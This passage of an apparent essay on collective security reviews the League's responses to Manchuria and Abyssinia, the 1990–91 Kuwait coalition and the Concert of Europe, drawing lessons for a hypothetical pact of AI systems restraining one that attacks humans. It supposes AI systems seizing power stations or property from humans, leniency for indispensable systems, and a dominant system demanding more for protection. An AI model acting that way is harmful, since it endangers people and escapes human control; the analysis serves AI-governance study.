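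A few days after the Assembly's vote, Britain stopped licensing arms exports to both Japan and China. Japan made most of its own weapons and China bought many abroad, so the embargo threatened the victim more than the attacker. No other major supplier followed, and Britain lifted the embargo after about two weeks.

### Refusing to recognise the conquest

The main penalty for Japan came from the United States. On 7 January 1932, four days after Chinchow fell, Secretary of State Henry Stimson told Japan and China that his government would not recognise any situation, treaty or agreement brought about by violating the Pact of Paris, the 1928 treaty in which both had renounced war. The League's Assembly adopted much the same policy on 11 March. Sir John Simon, the British foreign secretary, told the Commons that every delegation present had voted in favour except Japan and China, which abstained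 (Hansard, 1932). Under the Assembly's rules, this gave the resolution the full effect of a unanimous vote.

Governments agreed so readily because the policy required almost no sacrifice. It denied Manchukuo wide acceptance for several years. Only Japan had recognised it when the Assembly voted in February 1933. El Salvador followed in 1934, and Italy and Germany later in the decade. The policy also preserved China's legal claim until Japan's defeat in 1945. But it did not get Japan to withdraw any troops, because Japan could run Manchuria's railways and mines without other governments' approval.

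Non-recognition would hurt an AI system more if it had stolen something worth little without others' cooperation, such as company shares. A registrar can refuse to record the new owner, and buyers can refuse to deal. A system that had seized a power station and needed only the electricity could ignore non-recognition, as Japan did.

### Too little power, or too little will

Historians disagree about whether the League's members could have done much more. In *The Limits of Foreign Policy* (1972), Christopher Thorne emphasised how little pressure the Western powers could apply in East Asia and how dangerous it would have been to confront Japan. In *A History of the League of Nations* (1952), F. P. Walters, a former deputy secretary-general of the League, put more of the blame on governments, above all those of the great powers. He thought they had not seriously tried to use the authority the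 Covenant gave them.

The military facts support Thorne. No member had an army near Manchuria, and the two powers best placed to press Japan, the United States and the Soviet Union, had no obligations to the League. According to *After the Enquiry*, Sweden, Ireland, Switzerland, Czechoslovakia and Spain were among those hoping for a swift decision against Japan, while Britain and France tried to persuade Japan to make concessions. The smaller states would not have had to fight, and any reprisal would probably have fallen on British and French possessions in Asia, so their demands for firmness do not prove that they were more principled.

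But a shortage of warships does not explain why members also failed to take milder steps, such as withdrawing their ambassadors from Tokyo. Some seem to have been unwilling even to speak against Japan. Lester reported a journalist's complaint that, apart from the Council's president, only the British and Spanish delegates had joined in the decisive debate of October 1931, although other countries had just as much at stake in the League's promise of security.

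Western governments were more active when fighting broke out at Shanghai in January 1932. Britain and the United States sent reinforcements to protect the foreign settlement there, their diplomats helped arrange an armistice in May, and Japan withdrew most of its troops. This supports Walters, because the powers made a greater effort where they had more to lose. It is weaker evidence that they could have saved Manchuria, since Japan had no comparable plan to keep Shanghai.

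Each explanation is probably right, but for different measures. Lack of power is a good explanation for why nobody tried to drive out the Kwantung Army. Lack of will better explains why members took so few of the steps that demanded little of them, especially in the first weeks, when the civilian government in Tokyo was still trying to restrain its officers and outside pressure might have helped. Pressure could also have backfired, as Stimson feared, by rallying the Japanese public behind the army.

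A pact among AI systems could correct a lack of power in advance. It would need to include the systems whose trade or computing power could sustain a violator, and its members would need some means of stopping an attack where one was likely. More power would not help if the systems lacked the will to use it.

### What better evidence would change

An AI pact could avoid several of the League's procedural faults. It could require tamper-proof records of what each system did; similar records might have shown within hours who laid the charge at Mukden. Inspectors already in place would not have taken seven months to arrive or depended on the accused for transport. Records would be less useful against a system that worked through others, as the Japanese officers did when they used local Chinese figures to proclaim Manchukuo. They also could not settle whether an act was justified. A system that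 cut off a hospital's computers might admit it but claim that it was stopping an intruder, and members would then have to judge whether its response was proportionate.

Better evidence would not have removed Japan's vote in October 1931 either. That required a rule that didn't count the accused's vote, which the Covenant already had in Article 15. Such a rule is a simple remedy when the accused has no allies, but a powerful AI system may have trading partners whose votes still count, and it can leave the pact after losing, as Japan left the League.

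A pact can also reduce the harm from a slow inquiry by requiring both sides to stop and withdraw before anyone decides who is at fault. The League had done this in October 1925, after Greek troops crossed into Bulgaria following a border shooting. The Council, acting under the same Article 11, gave both sides sixty hours to withdraw, and Greece complied. A commission then investigated, and the Council adopted its findings and set the compensation Greece had to pay. Greece could have voted against the Council as Japan did, but it was a small state facing great powers that agreed with one another and could easily have blockaded its ports. Japan was a great power, and by February 1933 forty-two governments had accepted the evidence against it without imposing sanctions.

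## Abyssinia, 1935–36: sanctions that spared the decisive goods

Two and a half years after the vote on Manchuria, the League condemned another great power, and this time its members imposed sanctions. Italy invaded Ethiopia, which many Europeans called Abyssinia, on 3 October 1935. There was little to investigate, because Italy's dictator, Benito Mussolini, had spent months massing an army in the neighbouring colonies of Eritrea and Somaliland. An article on the history site Bunk puts that army at nearly 390,000 troops and 100,000 support staff. Ethiopia had been appealing to the League since January.

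The Council found on 7 October that Italy had gone to war in disregard of the Covenant. By 11 October, eight days after the invasion, fifty governments in the Assembly had agreed, whereas the Assembly had needed 17 months to reach its finding against Japan. According to Together We Learn's *League of Nations Sanctions*, only Italy voted against, while Albania, Austria and Hungary, which depended on Italy or sympathised with its fascist government, abstained. Italy's vote could not block the sanctions because the 1921 resolutions left each member to judge for itself. This had weakened the duty to enforce, but it also let willing governments act without the accused state's consent.

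### Four bans and an open canal

Ristuccia's *1935 Sanctions Against Italy* describes the four main measures that the participating governments agreed on, which took effect on 18 November. They stopped selling arms to Italy, lending to its government and businesses, and buying Italian goods other than gold and silver. They also stopped selling Italy certain war materials, such as rubber and tin, that came mainly from League members.

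Article 16 required members to cut off all trade at once, so the sanctions were much weaker than members had promised. The list of banned exports left out oil, coal, steel, pig iron, copper and cotton. The committee reasoned that Italy could buy these from countries outside the League, so a ban would only shift the business to them. As a result, members kept selling Italy most of what it needed to fight. Winston Churchill later pointed out that the list did include aluminium, one of the few metals that Italy produced in surplus.

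The Suez Canal also stayed open. Nearly all of Italy's troops and supplies passed through it, and Britain had forces in Egypt that could have closed it. An 1888 convention guaranteed passage to every country's ships in war as well as peace, but Britain left the canal open mainly because Italy would probably have treated closure as an act of war. According to the historian E. M. Robertson, whom Ristuccia quotes, the British Admiralty thought that a blockade and the closure of the canal would bring Italy to its knees.

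On 2 November the Canadian delegate, Walter Riddell, proposed adding oil, coal, iron and steel to the list. The committee accepted this in principle but put off applying it. A month later the Canadian government announced that Riddell had spoken only for himself.

### Italy's trade and gold

The sanctions did hurt Italy. Its foreign trade was well above normal in November because it had stocked up in the weeks before the sanctions began, but League figures in Papers Past show trade falling to 79% of normal in December and 55% by February 1936. In January, Italy imported only 30% of its usual quantity of wheat.

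According to Together We Learn's *A History of Early Twentieth Century Ethiopia*, the Bank of Italy's gold reserves fell from 5.8 billion lire in December 1934 to 3.9 billion in October 1935, and to 2.2 billion in August 1936. Italy lost slightly more gold in the ten months before October 1935, while preparing for war, than in the ten months after. At the later rate, the remaining gold would have lasted about another thirteen months. This may be an overestimate, because the later period includes three months after the fall of Addis Ababa, when the war cost less.

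Strang (2024), in *Collective failure*, which summarizes his research in Italian, British, League and American archives, says the boycott of Italian exports needed roughly a year to exhaust Italy's foreign currency. League members had expected to have that long. Many observers thought the war would last more than a year, and an October 1935 estimate in Papers Past's *Efficacy of Trade Ban* was that Italy's gold and foreign credits would last about fifteen months. But the war ended sooner. Italian aircraft dropped poison gas on soldiers and civilians, and early in 1936 the Italians broke up three large Ethiopian armies in the north. They defeated the emperor's force at Maychew at the end of March and entered the capital, Addis Ababa, on 5 May, less than six months after sanctions began.

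### Would an oil embargo have stopped the war?

Strang thinks an oil embargo might have worked faster. F. P. Walters, the League's historian, was more certain, writing that the Italians would have had to retreat because they were fighting with aircraft, tanks and lorries. Mussolini reportedly told Hitler in 1938 that an oil embargo would have forced him to leave Ethiopia within a week. But this comes from the memoirs of Hitler's interpreter, and Mussolini had good reason to tell his new ally how close the democracies had come to beating him.

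In February 1936, a League committee of experts studying an oil embargo estimated that Italy had at least 700,000 tonnes of oil and oil products in December 1935, while its forces in Africa used 20,000 to 30,000 tonnes a month. The army could have fought for nearly two years on those stocks if it had first claim on them. But Italy would also have needed fuel for its economy and for its navy, in case Britain entered the war. An embargo would therefore have had to work mainly by making Mussolini fear for his position at home and in the Mediterranean. The experts thought that even a universal embargo would need three to three and a half months to take full effect.

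In a working paper, the economic historian Ristuccia tried to estimate the damage within Italy if League members had also banned sales of coal and crude oil to it from November 1935 until sanctions ended. He assumed conditions that favoured the embargo. Every League member would take part, as would every non-member except Germany and the United States. Germany would sell Italy no more coal than it actually did, and American companies would keep their oil sales to peacetime levels.

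Italy would have survived the coal ban. Ristuccia estimated that it needed 11 million tonnes over the eight months and would still have had 8.6 million, more than half of it from Germany. A 22% shortage would have been ruinous if spread evenly across all users, but industry needed only 6.4 million tonnes. Most of the rest went to heating, so the government could have kept the factories running by leaving homes cold and slowing construction, which it had already begun to do.

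For crude oil, he used monthly figures from 1930 to 1935 to estimate how the amount Italy needed for each unit of industrial output varied with wages, other import prices, the stock of machinery and the season. He then projected this need forward to March–June 1936, when the embargo would have begun to reduce production, and compared it with what American companies might have supplied:

| American crude oil per month | Italian response | Industrial production |
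|---|---|---|
| About 11,400 tonnes, the highest monthly figure since 1929 | None | Falls by 28% |
| About 11,400 tonnes | Government doubles the price of oil relative to wages | Almost unchanged |
| About 2,000 tonnes, the average for 1930–35 | None | Falls by 80% |

The result depends almost entirely on what "peacetime level" means. Since the United States had made no binding promise, Ristuccia concluded that an embargo by the League alone would have failed. But his monthly projections are shaky. In them, Italy's need for crude falls from about 32,000 tonnes in May to nothing in June, which is implausible for a working economy. The calculation also covers only crude, although Italy had little refining capacity and bought most of its fuel already refined.

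In the published article, *The 1935 Sanctions against Italy* (2000), Ristuccia included fuel oil and the heavy residues that refineries turned into lighter fuels. He reversed his conclusion about oil, finding that the League could have succeeded if the United States had merely held its exports of each banned product to peacetime levels. This is plausible because American companies provided less than a fifth of Italy's imported fuel oil and petrol in every month from July 1934 to June 1935, according to figures in the working paper. The League's members and the other countries in Ristuccia's imagined embargo could have cut off most of the rest.

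But American exports rose above peacetime levels, and Strang reports that oil shipments to Italy increased fivefold. President Franklin Roosevelt had no legal power to stop them, and The Nation's *Do Sanctions Work?* reports that the Senate refused to give him any. League members cited this as a reason not to impose an embargo, while senators had little reason to restrict American companies when League members were still selling oil. Ristuccia believes that Britain and France could have persuaded the United States to join if they had tried, but he calls this a personal opinion.

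An oil embargo that began with the other sanctions on 18 November could have taken full effect by late February or early March, while large Ethiopian armies were still fighting. Anthony Eden, Britain's foreign secretary, proposed one on 2 March. Even if every country had agreed that day, it would not have taken full effect until June, a month after Addis Ababa fell.

### A partner too useful to lose

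France needed Italy's help against Germany and could get nothing comparable from Ethiopia, so it did not want to punish Italy. When Austrian Nazis murdered their country's chancellor in July 1934, Mussolini sent troops to the Austrian frontier to warn Hitler off. In January 1935 the French foreign minister, Pierre Laval, settled France's colonial disputes with Italy, and in April Britain, France and Italy met at Stresa in northern Italy and agreed to support Austria's independence. If Italy stayed friendly, the French army could also move troops from the Alps to the German border.

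This kind of loss can change the result in the earlier illustration with six AI systems. If acting also destroys a partnership with the attacker worth 1.5, even a decisive guarantor would lose 3.5 to gain 3, so it will hold back, though it may oppose the attack as much as before. An AI system that supplied the others with chips or electricity could therefore expect more leniency than an easily replaced system that had done the same thing to humans.

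Britain would almost certainly have won a war with Italy, but the fighting might have sunk or damaged battleships that the navy would need if Japan attacked British possessions in Asia. British voters, however, strongly supported the League. In the Peace Ballot, an unofficial national poll whose results came out in June 1935, more than ten million people favoured economic sanctions against an aggressor, and nearly seven million favoured military ones. With an election coming in November, Strang writes, the cabinet felt it had to support sanctions, though its leading members wanted above all to avoid war.

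The British foreign secretary, Sir Samuel Hoare, promised more in public than he had agreed to in private. On 11 September he told the Assembly that Britain stood for "steady and collective resistance to all acts of unprovoked aggression". The day before, he and Laval had ruled out a blockade and closing the canal, which left only limited economic sanctions, to be introduced in stages. Mussolini could see that the two governments were being careful even without knowing about this agreement.

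In early December the British cabinet agreed in principle to support an oil embargo. On 7 December Hoare went to Paris, where he and Laval drew up a peace plan. According to Together We Learn's *Anglo-French Diplomacy, and the Initial Italo-Ethiopian Campaign of 1935-6*, the plan was meant to make the embargo unnecessary. Italy would have received large areas of northern and south-eastern Ethiopia, more than it had conquered by then, and economic control over a vast zone in the south. Ethiopia would have kept the rest and gained a narrow strip of land leading to a port.

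The plan leaked to French newspapers within days. The outcry in Britain forced Hoare to resign on 18 December, and Laval's government fell in January. The governments dropped the plan, but the oil embargo had lost its momentum, and the committee did not return to it until the new year. Eden tried again to secure an embargo in March, but opponents in the British and French cabinets blocked him. On 7 March Hitler sent troops into the Rhineland, which Germany had promised to keep demilitarised, and France became even less willing to quarrel with Italy.

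The Hoare–Laval plan shows that guarantors can also avoid the burden of enforcement by offering the attacker part of what it wants at the victim's expense. This can suit both the guarantors and the attacker. AI systems could likewise end a burdensome dispute by letting an attacker keep some of the property it had taken from humans. A pact could forbid separate settlements or require human consent to them. In 1935, though, the leak did more than any rule to stop the plan, because British ministers answered to voters who cared about the League.

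Britain and France also lost Italy as a partner. Italy resented even the weak sanctions and moved towards Germany during 1936. Ristuccia argues that the two governments had to choose between Italy and the League and lost both by refusing to choose. Fully accepting the conquest might have kept Italy friendly, and an oil embargo might have driven it to Germany sooner. The limited sanctions still did much of the damage to the partnership, and they hardly protected Abyssinia.

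### Sharing the losses

Most members had no fleet to lose, but some lost important trade. A League report of April 1936, in Papers Past's *Effects of Sanctions*, found that the average enforcing state had lost 44% of its exports to Italy. Britain lost a far larger share, as its monthly exports to Italy fell from about 1.8 million gold dollars in February 1935 to 82,100 in early 1936. Britain could bear this because it had a large economy and many other customers, but Yugoslavia had previously sent Italy about a fifth of all its exports.

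In October 1935 the League's sanctions committee added a fifth proposal, which asked members to buy more from the states that lost most from the sanctions. This was meant to carry out Article 16's promise of mutual support against such losses. Britain and a few others gave Yugoslavia modest trade concessions, but each government decided how much to help. There was no common fund, and no state had a right to a fixed amount of compensation.

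Members also promised in Article 16 of *The Covenant of the League of Nations* to support one another in "resisting any special measures aimed at one of their number". Britain needed this help most, because Italy would probably have aimed any retaliation at the British fleet. Laval promised French naval support in October after Britain pressed him, but the French navy made few preparations to give it. Greece, Turkey and Yugoslavia gave similar assurances during the winter. Their ports would have been useful, but Britain would still have done most of the fighting.

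Sharing losses can lead guarantors to enforce even in the version of the illustration where success is worth only 1.4 to each of them and nobody would otherwise act. The three systems needed to stop the attacker would spend 6 between them. If all five guarantors split that equally, each pays 1.2 and comes out 0.2 ahead of where it would be if nobody had acted. But members may break a promise to reimburse the enforcers once the danger has passed. They could avoid this by paying beforehand into a fund whose controller could release the money without asking them again, but the League had no such fund.

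### Joining, and paying enough

Ristuccia names eight League members that opposed the sanctions, including Switzerland, Austria and Hungary, but nearly all the others adopted them, often within weeks. The League never again came close to this level of participation, but the sacrifices its members accepted were far less impressive. Governments gave up arms sales, loans and Italian imports, but kept selling the goods that Italy might have attacked them for withholding.

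The same can happen in the six-system illustration if members can choose how much to contribute. Stopping the attacker takes a total effort of 6. If each of the five guarantors contributes 1, all have joined, but the total is only 5 and the attacker wins. Members can still benefit from contributing little, because each can tell its voters, owners or partners that it has kept its promise. A fine for standing aside would not help, since every member has joined. The pact would have to state how much each member owes and which goods or services it must cut off first.

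AI systems could easily make such token contributions. A member might refuse to buy services from a violator but keep renting it computing power, arguing that a supplier outside the pact would do so anyway. Sometimes that would be true, as it partly was with oil. Members could test the claim by asking what share of the violator's needs outsiders could meet, how quickly and at what price. The League's experts asked these questions about oil, but they first met in February 1936, four months after the invasion. Members of a pact could work out the answers before any attack.

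### A slow remedy and a short war

Historians who think the League never had a chance can point to governments that would not risk war and to the United States, which the League could not control. Strang concludes that no nation would have fought Italy to defend Ethiopia. The Italian army's fuel stocks also make it doubtful that an embargo could have stopped its campaign. On this view, League members did about as much as they ever would.

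There is also good evidence that the policy was more than a gesture. *Sanctions and Security* (Baer, 1973) argues that League members thought limited sanctions had a fair chance of success and expected them to push Italy into negotiations over time. Political events and the collapse of Ethiopian resistance upset that timetable. According to the historian Nicholas Mulder, cited in Providence's *Relearning the Economic Lessons of Great Power Conflict* (2023), British officials later thought Italy had escaped financial catastrophe because it could still buy key commodities and won before its reserves ran out.

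The League's sanctions probably came closer to bankrupting Italy than to saving Ethiopia. Its members chose measures that they could afford and that might have worked in a year or two, but only if Ethiopia held out that long could they protect it. Mussolini also might not have backed down as soon as the money ran out. He blamed the sanctions for Italian hardships, and in December 1935 large numbers of Italians gave their gold wedding rings to the state. If an AI system attacked humans, slow sanctions would likewise protect people only if they could hold out until the sanctions worked.

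Emperor Haile Selassie, who had left Ethiopia on 2 May, addressed the Assembly on 30 June 1936. In Haile Selassie (1936), *Appeal to The League of Nations*, he demanded the help promised to Ethiopia "eight months ago", when fifty nations had found Italy guilty. He described Italian aircraft spraying poison over soldiers, villages, cattle and water. He said he had never expected other governments to shed their soldiers' blood for Ethiopia, but they had refused his repeated requests for money to buy arms. He also complained that the railway from the French port of Djibouti, on which Ethiopia had been unable to move arms freely, now supplied the Italian occupiers.

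His complaint is hard to answer with the reasons governments gave for sparing oil. A loan to Ethiopia would not have needed American cooperation, and it would have carried less risk of war than closing the canal. It would also have helped the sanctions by giving Ethiopian forces a better chance of lasting until Italy's gold ran out. *God Will Remember*, a press report of the speech in Papers Past, describes the delegates as visibly embarrassed.

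On 4 July the Assembly decided to end the sanctions, and members lifted them on 15 July. The Assembly also rejected Ethiopia's request for a £10 million loan to continue the resistance, with 23 delegations against, 25 abstaining and only Ethiopia in favour.

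## Kuwait, 1990–91: a joint response that worked

The liberation of Kuwait is the strongest modern case for collective security. Iraq invaded its small, oil-rich neighbour on 2 August 1990 and soon occupied all of it. Within seven months, an international coalition had driven out the Iraqi army and restored the Kuwaiti government.

The United Nations had a better procedure than the League. Its Security Council could make decisions on threats to peace that bound every UN member, so governments no longer each decided for themselves whether a breach had occurred. A decision needed nine of the Council's fifteen votes, and any of the five permanent members (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) could block it by voting against. Iraq had no seat on the Council in 1990, so it could not block a decision.

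### From condemnation to war

The UN Security Council met on the day of the invasion. Its *Resolution 660* (1990) condemned the invasion and demanded that Iraq withdraw "immediately and unconditionally" to its positions of the day before. Fourteen members voted in favour and Yemen did not vote.

Four days later the Council ordered all states to stop trading with Iraq and occupied Kuwait, except for medicine and, in humanitarian circumstances, food. Cuba and Yemen abstained. Unlike the sanctions on Italy, these covered oil, which earned nearly all of Iraq's foreign currency. Turkey and Saudi Arabia closed the pipelines that carried Iraqi oil to the sea. On 8 August Iraq announced that it had annexed Kuwait, and the next day all fifteen Council members declared the annexation void. On 25 August the Council let navies stop ships to enforce the embargo.

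In December, CIA director William Webster told Congress that the embargo had blocked more than 90% of Iraq's imports and 97% of its exports. But he could not assure Congress that hardship would make Iraq's president, Saddam Hussein, leave Kuwait. Several senators and retired American commanders wanted to give the embargo a year or more to work.

On 29 November, the UN Security Council's *Resolution 678* (1990) gave Iraq "one final opportunity" to leave Kuwait by 15 January 1991. After that, states cooperating with Kuwait could "use all necessary means" to get Iraq out. According to a chronology in the Los Angeles Times, every Council member agreed that this phrase would permit a military strike. Twelve members voted in favour, Cuba and Yemen voted against, and China abstained.

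The bombing began on 17 January and the ground offensive on 24 February. The coalition stopped fighting about a hundred hours later, on 28 February.

### Who fought and who paid

In *Allied Contributions in Support of Operations Desert Shield and Desert Storm*, Conahan (1991), reporting to Congress for the General Accounting Office (GAO), counted 36 countries that had sent forces or support units to the Gulf. Walker, in *The Crisis over Kuwait, August 1990*, gives the coalition 28 members. Conahan's count may be higher because it includes countries that only sent medical teams or helped to enforce the embargo. The American force numbered 540,000, and most estimates put the American share of the coalition's troops at around 70%.

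In early February 1991 Silverstein (1991), in *Keeping an Eye on the Allies*, complained that America was "carrying almost all of the burden". Among its NATO allies, he thought, only Britain was giving respectable military help, with 40,000 personnel. He was largely right about the fighting but wrong about the money. Other governments pledged the United States about $54 billion in cash, fuel, transport and other support, as Conahan's figures show:

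| Contributor | Pledge to the United States ($ billion) | Share of all pledges |
|---|---|---|
| Saudi Arabia | 16.8 | 31% |
| Kuwait | 16.0 | 30% |
| Japan | 10.1 | 19% |
| Germany | 6.6 | 12% |
| United Arab Emirates | 4.1 | 8% |
| South Korea and others | 0.4 | 1% |

By November 1991 other states had paid $50.5 billion, or 94% of what they had promised, according to GAO's *Persian Gulf* (1991). That covered roughly five-sixths of the $61 billion or so that the operation had added to American military costs, but only about half of the full cost, which Conahan put at over $100 billion. The full cost includes about $50 billion to pay, equip and maintain the force, and up to $10 billion for related costs such as forgiving Egypt's $7 billion debt. Conahan expected the contributions to meet all the new spending, but GAO's *Operation Desert Shield/Storm* (1992) found that they would fall somewhat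 short.

These payments are impressive because the promises behind them were loose. The Los Angeles Times opinion article *Our Ounce of Prevention Saves the Allies Billions* reports that Japan at first offered $1 billion, and that a German official said of the deployment that "it should be paid for by one nation" because it was mainly American. Conahan knew of no formal written agreement on the disputed Japanese and Korean pledges for 1991. American officials thought Japan had promised the United States a further $9 billion in January, but Japan announced in February that the money was for all the multinational forces. The United States accepted Japan's position in July.

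*Burden-sharing in the Persian Gulf War* (Bennett, Lepgold and Unger, 1994) examines whether a state's contribution depends mainly on its size, as many earlier studies had suggested, or equally on how threatened it feels, how much it depends on its allies and how its domestic institutions work. Size explains these pledges poorly, since Kuwait promised more than Japan. Kuwait was paying for its own rescue, and Saudi Arabia feared that Iraq would attack it next. Japan and Germany would have had secure oil supplies whether or not they paid, but both relied for their defence on the United States, which was pressing them hard.

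Governments also did more than in 1935 for countries that lost trade. Twenty-four governments and the European Commission pledged $16.2 billion to Egypt, Turkey, Jordan and others hurt by the crisis, and had paid $10.6 billion by October 1991. This aid was again voluntary. Eighteen more states, from Bangladesh to Uruguay, asked for help under Article 50 of the UN Charter, which entitles a state to consult the Council about its losses but not to receive compensation.

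### Why the Council could agree

Other governments could see what Iraq had done without sending a commission to investigate. Iraq first claimed that Kuwaiti revolutionaries had invited its troops, but it abandoned this story within a week by annexing the country. Iraq also had real grievances about oil production and debts, as Japan had in Manchuria, but few governments thought these could justify abolishing a UN member.

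No permanent member had enough reason to protect Iraq. The Soviet Union had been Iraq's main arms supplier, but it voted for both Resolution 660 (1990) and Resolution 678 (1990), according to the Council's voting records. An encyclopedia article, *United Nations Security Council Resolution 678*, reports that the United States persuaded Saudi Arabia to promise the Soviet Union $1 billion in aid. China wanted to end the diplomatic isolation that followed the 1989 killings around Tiananmen Square, which gave it a reason to abstain instead of using its veto. MERIP's *The Use and Abuse of the UN in the Gulf Crisis* (1991) attributes the Council's unusual harmony to the state of East–West relations.

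Agreement over Kuwait did not make the Council impartial. The United States cast two vetoes in 1990, according to the United Nations' *Meetings conducted by the Security Council in 1990*. One was on Panama, which American troops had invaded in December 1989, and the other was on the Arab territories that Israel occupied. Permanent members can use the veto to protect themselves or their allies, as Russia and China later did over Syria.

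Iraq was also much weaker than its opponents. It had one of the world's largest armies, but its economy was tiny beside America's and the embargo had cut off its arms supplies. The Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Hails Gulf Victory but Admits Lapses* reports that the Pentagon later boasted of "one of the fastest and most complete victories in military history". Iraq's weakness was less obvious before the war, when many Americans feared thousands of deaths. The Senate approved the use of force by only 52 votes to 47, so three senators could have reversed the result by switching sides, though President George H. W. Bush said he did not need their approval.

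The United States was willing to take the risk partly because of oil. In September 1990 Bush told Congress that Iraq held about 10% of the world's proven oil reserves and that adding Kuwait's would double its share. Iraqi troops in Kuwait also threatened Saudi Arabia, which had far more oil.

The response to Iraq's earlier conduct shows how much these interests mattered. When Iraq invaded Iran in September 1980, the Council asked both sides to stop fighting but did not demand that Iraq withdraw. The Soviet Union and France sold Iraq weapons during that war, and the United States gave it intelligence. In March 1988 Iraqi aircraft killed several thousand Kurds with poison gas in the Iraqi town of Halabja. The Council condemned the use of chemical weapons in the war but imposed no sanctions. By 1990 Iran was no longer the main worry, and the country Iraq invaded was a friendly oil producer.

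The Kurds are a closer parallel than Kuwait to humans living under the control of a hostile AI system. Kuwait had a recognised government, a seat at the UN and large foreign investments it could use to pay its rescuers. In March 1991 Kurds and Shia Muslims rebelled against Saddam Hussein, and his army crushed them while American troops were still in southern Iraq. The United States, Britain and France set up a protected zone for Kurds in the north only after more than a million people had fled towards Turkey and Iran.

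### Korea, 1950

The UN had fought one similar war before. North Korea invaded South Korea on 25 June 1950, and that same day the Council called on it to withdraw. Two days later the Council recommended that members help South Korea. The Soviet Union, North Korea's patron, would almost certainly have vetoed this, but it had been boycotting the Council since January because the Nationalist government in Taiwan still held China's seat. The Soviet delegate returned on 1 August and blocked further decisions.

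Sixteen countries sent combat troops to fight in Korea, but the United States provided most of the foreign force and commanded it. President Harry Truman had ordered American aircraft and ships to support South Korea hours before the Security Council recommended help, so a Soviet veto might have denied him UN backing but not stopped him. The war ended in 1953 with an armistice close to the original border, after an advance into North Korea had brought China into the fighting. The coalition of 1991 avoided that mistake by stopping once Kuwait was free.

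### Collective security or an American war?

Supporters of the UN can say that the Charter worked much as its founders intended. The Council identified Iraq as the aggressor on the first day, tried an embargo, authorized force when Iraq still refused to leave, and restored Kuwait's independence. Bush also gave the limits of the UN mandate as one reason for not going on to Baghdad.

The Charter's founders, however, had wanted the Council to direct enforcement itself. Members were to promise it troops in agreements under Article 43, and the permanent members' chiefs of staff would guide their use. But in 1947 the permanent members could not agree on how large the forces should be or what each should contribute, and no state ever signed such an agreement. Resolution 678 therefore allowed states to fight but did not require them to. It asked them to keep the Council "regularly informed" but did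 not put the Council in command. The legal scholar Burns Weston criticised the Council for letting the United States manage the force, according to another copy of the encyclopedia article *United Nations Security Council Resolution 678*.

The timing also suggests that Washington was leading. General Norman Schwarzkopf, who commanded the American forces, presented a plan for an air and ground attack on 25 August, three months before the Council allowed one. On 8 November Bush announced that he was sending enough reinforcements for an offensive. These preparations don't show that the United States had decided to fight, but the main enforcer was already getting ready to act when the Council voted.

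Imagining the crisis first without the Council and then without the United States helps to judge between these readings. Without the Council, the United States would probably still have defended Saudi Arabia, and it might have attacked Iraq on the basis of Kuwait's right to ask for help in self-defence, which the embargo resolution had affirmed. But the embargo would have been easier to evade, and the United States would have had fewer partners and more trouble in the Senate. Without the United States, the Council could have passed the same resolutions, but no other member was likely to send half a million troops to the Gulf. The second reading therefore better explains why anyone fought, although the Council made the response broader and more lawful.

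### If no member is strong enough to lead

In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson explained how one member of a group can solve the free-rider problem for everybody. If a member gains enough from a shared result to justify producing it alone, it will do so even if the others contribute nothing. Olson called a group with such a member "privileged".

One change to the six-system illustration can show this. Suppose one system is three times as strong as each of the others, so that it can stop an ordinary attacker alone, at a total cost of 6. It will do so if it values success at more than 6. If it values success at only 3, as the others do, it would lose 3 by acting. But if the other four guarantors each paid it 1, it would gain 1 and each of them would gain 2, so all five would be better off than if nobody had acted. The payments to the United States worked in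 much the same way.

The pact could not then stop its strongest member. If stopping an attacker always takes three times its strength, stopping this one takes nine units, and the other five systems have five between them. Humans would be safe from the weaker systems only as long as the strongest chose to protect them. The strongest system could also demand more for its protection over time, because both the humans and the other systems would depend on it.

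Deterrence would also depend on the dominant guarantor's interests. On 25 July 1990 the American ambassador in Baghdad, April Glaspie, told Saddam Hussein that the United States had "no opinion" on his border dispute with Kuwait. Historians disagree about how much this influenced him, but he seems to have misjudged how the United States would respond. The Charter's general promise did not deter him, and he could not learn what the main enforcer would do without attacking. An AI system might misread a dominant guarantor in the same way, and humans would suffer the attack before the guarantor corrected the mistake.

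A pact among equals avoids these dangers, but it lacks the dominant power that made Kuwait's rescue possible. The large American deployment assured other governments that they would not face Iraq alone. Each guarantor in a pact of six equal systems would have to act without that assurance. Most of the governments that helped Kuwait joined an effort that would probably have succeeded without them, so their contributions are weak evidence of what they would have done if the outcome had depended on them.

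Equal systems could try to replace the leader with a joint force, built in advance and under a command that no single member controls. They would have to agree on what each must contribute and who may order the force into action, knowing that it might one day act against any of them. The UN's permanent members failed to agree on contributions in 1947, even though each could veto any use of the force against itself.

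## The Concert of Europe and its guarantees of Belgium and Luxembourg

Europe's great powers fought no war against one another between 1815 and 1854, although they had no joint force and none of them could dominate the rest. They relied on a concert, a standing practice in which a few of the strongest powers consult and act together. The encyclopedia article *Concert of Europe* describes it as "as much a state of mind as a formal organization". Britain, Austria, Prussia and Russia began it after defeating Napoleonic France, which they admitted in 1818. The five powers never promised to resist every aggressor, and small states had no general right to their help.

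### Restraint in return for a voice

A power that wanted to change a border needed the others' consent, often given at a conference. It accepted this limit because it would have the same say over their plans. In his 1985 article *From Balance to Concert*, Jervis writes that the powers "did not play the game as hard as they could" and did not exploit one another's temporary weaknesses.

He describes several habits that made cheating harder. The powers met often. They negotiated jointly with outsiders such as Turkey, which put more pressure on the outsider and let each power check that the others were not making private gains. When Britain, France and Russia pressed Turkey to give up Greece, they renounced any new territory, exclusive influence or special trading rights. Governments also told one another about plans they knew the others would dislike. They lost the advantage of surprise but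 learned how much opposition to expect while they could still back down.

Britain was the least enthusiastic member. It suspected that Austria, Prussia and Russia wanted conferences mainly to justify crushing revolutions, and it often stayed away. George Canning, its foreign secretary in the 1820s, joked that conferences were useless when the powers agreed and dangerous when they did not. Jennifer Mitzen is more positive in *Power in Concert*, arguing that commitments the powers made together in a forum restrained them because others then expected them to behave consistently, though she admits that this did not always work.

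### Why the powers held back

Jervis counts only three concerts in modern history, the one that began in 1815 and two very brief ones after the world wars. Each followed a long war against a state that had tried to dominate the rest. Such a war changes what governments stand to gain and lose. The victors fear that if they quarrel, the defeated enemy will recover and they will have to fight it again. They remember how destructive the war was. After 1815 they also believed that another war could set off revolutions, which threatened all of them.

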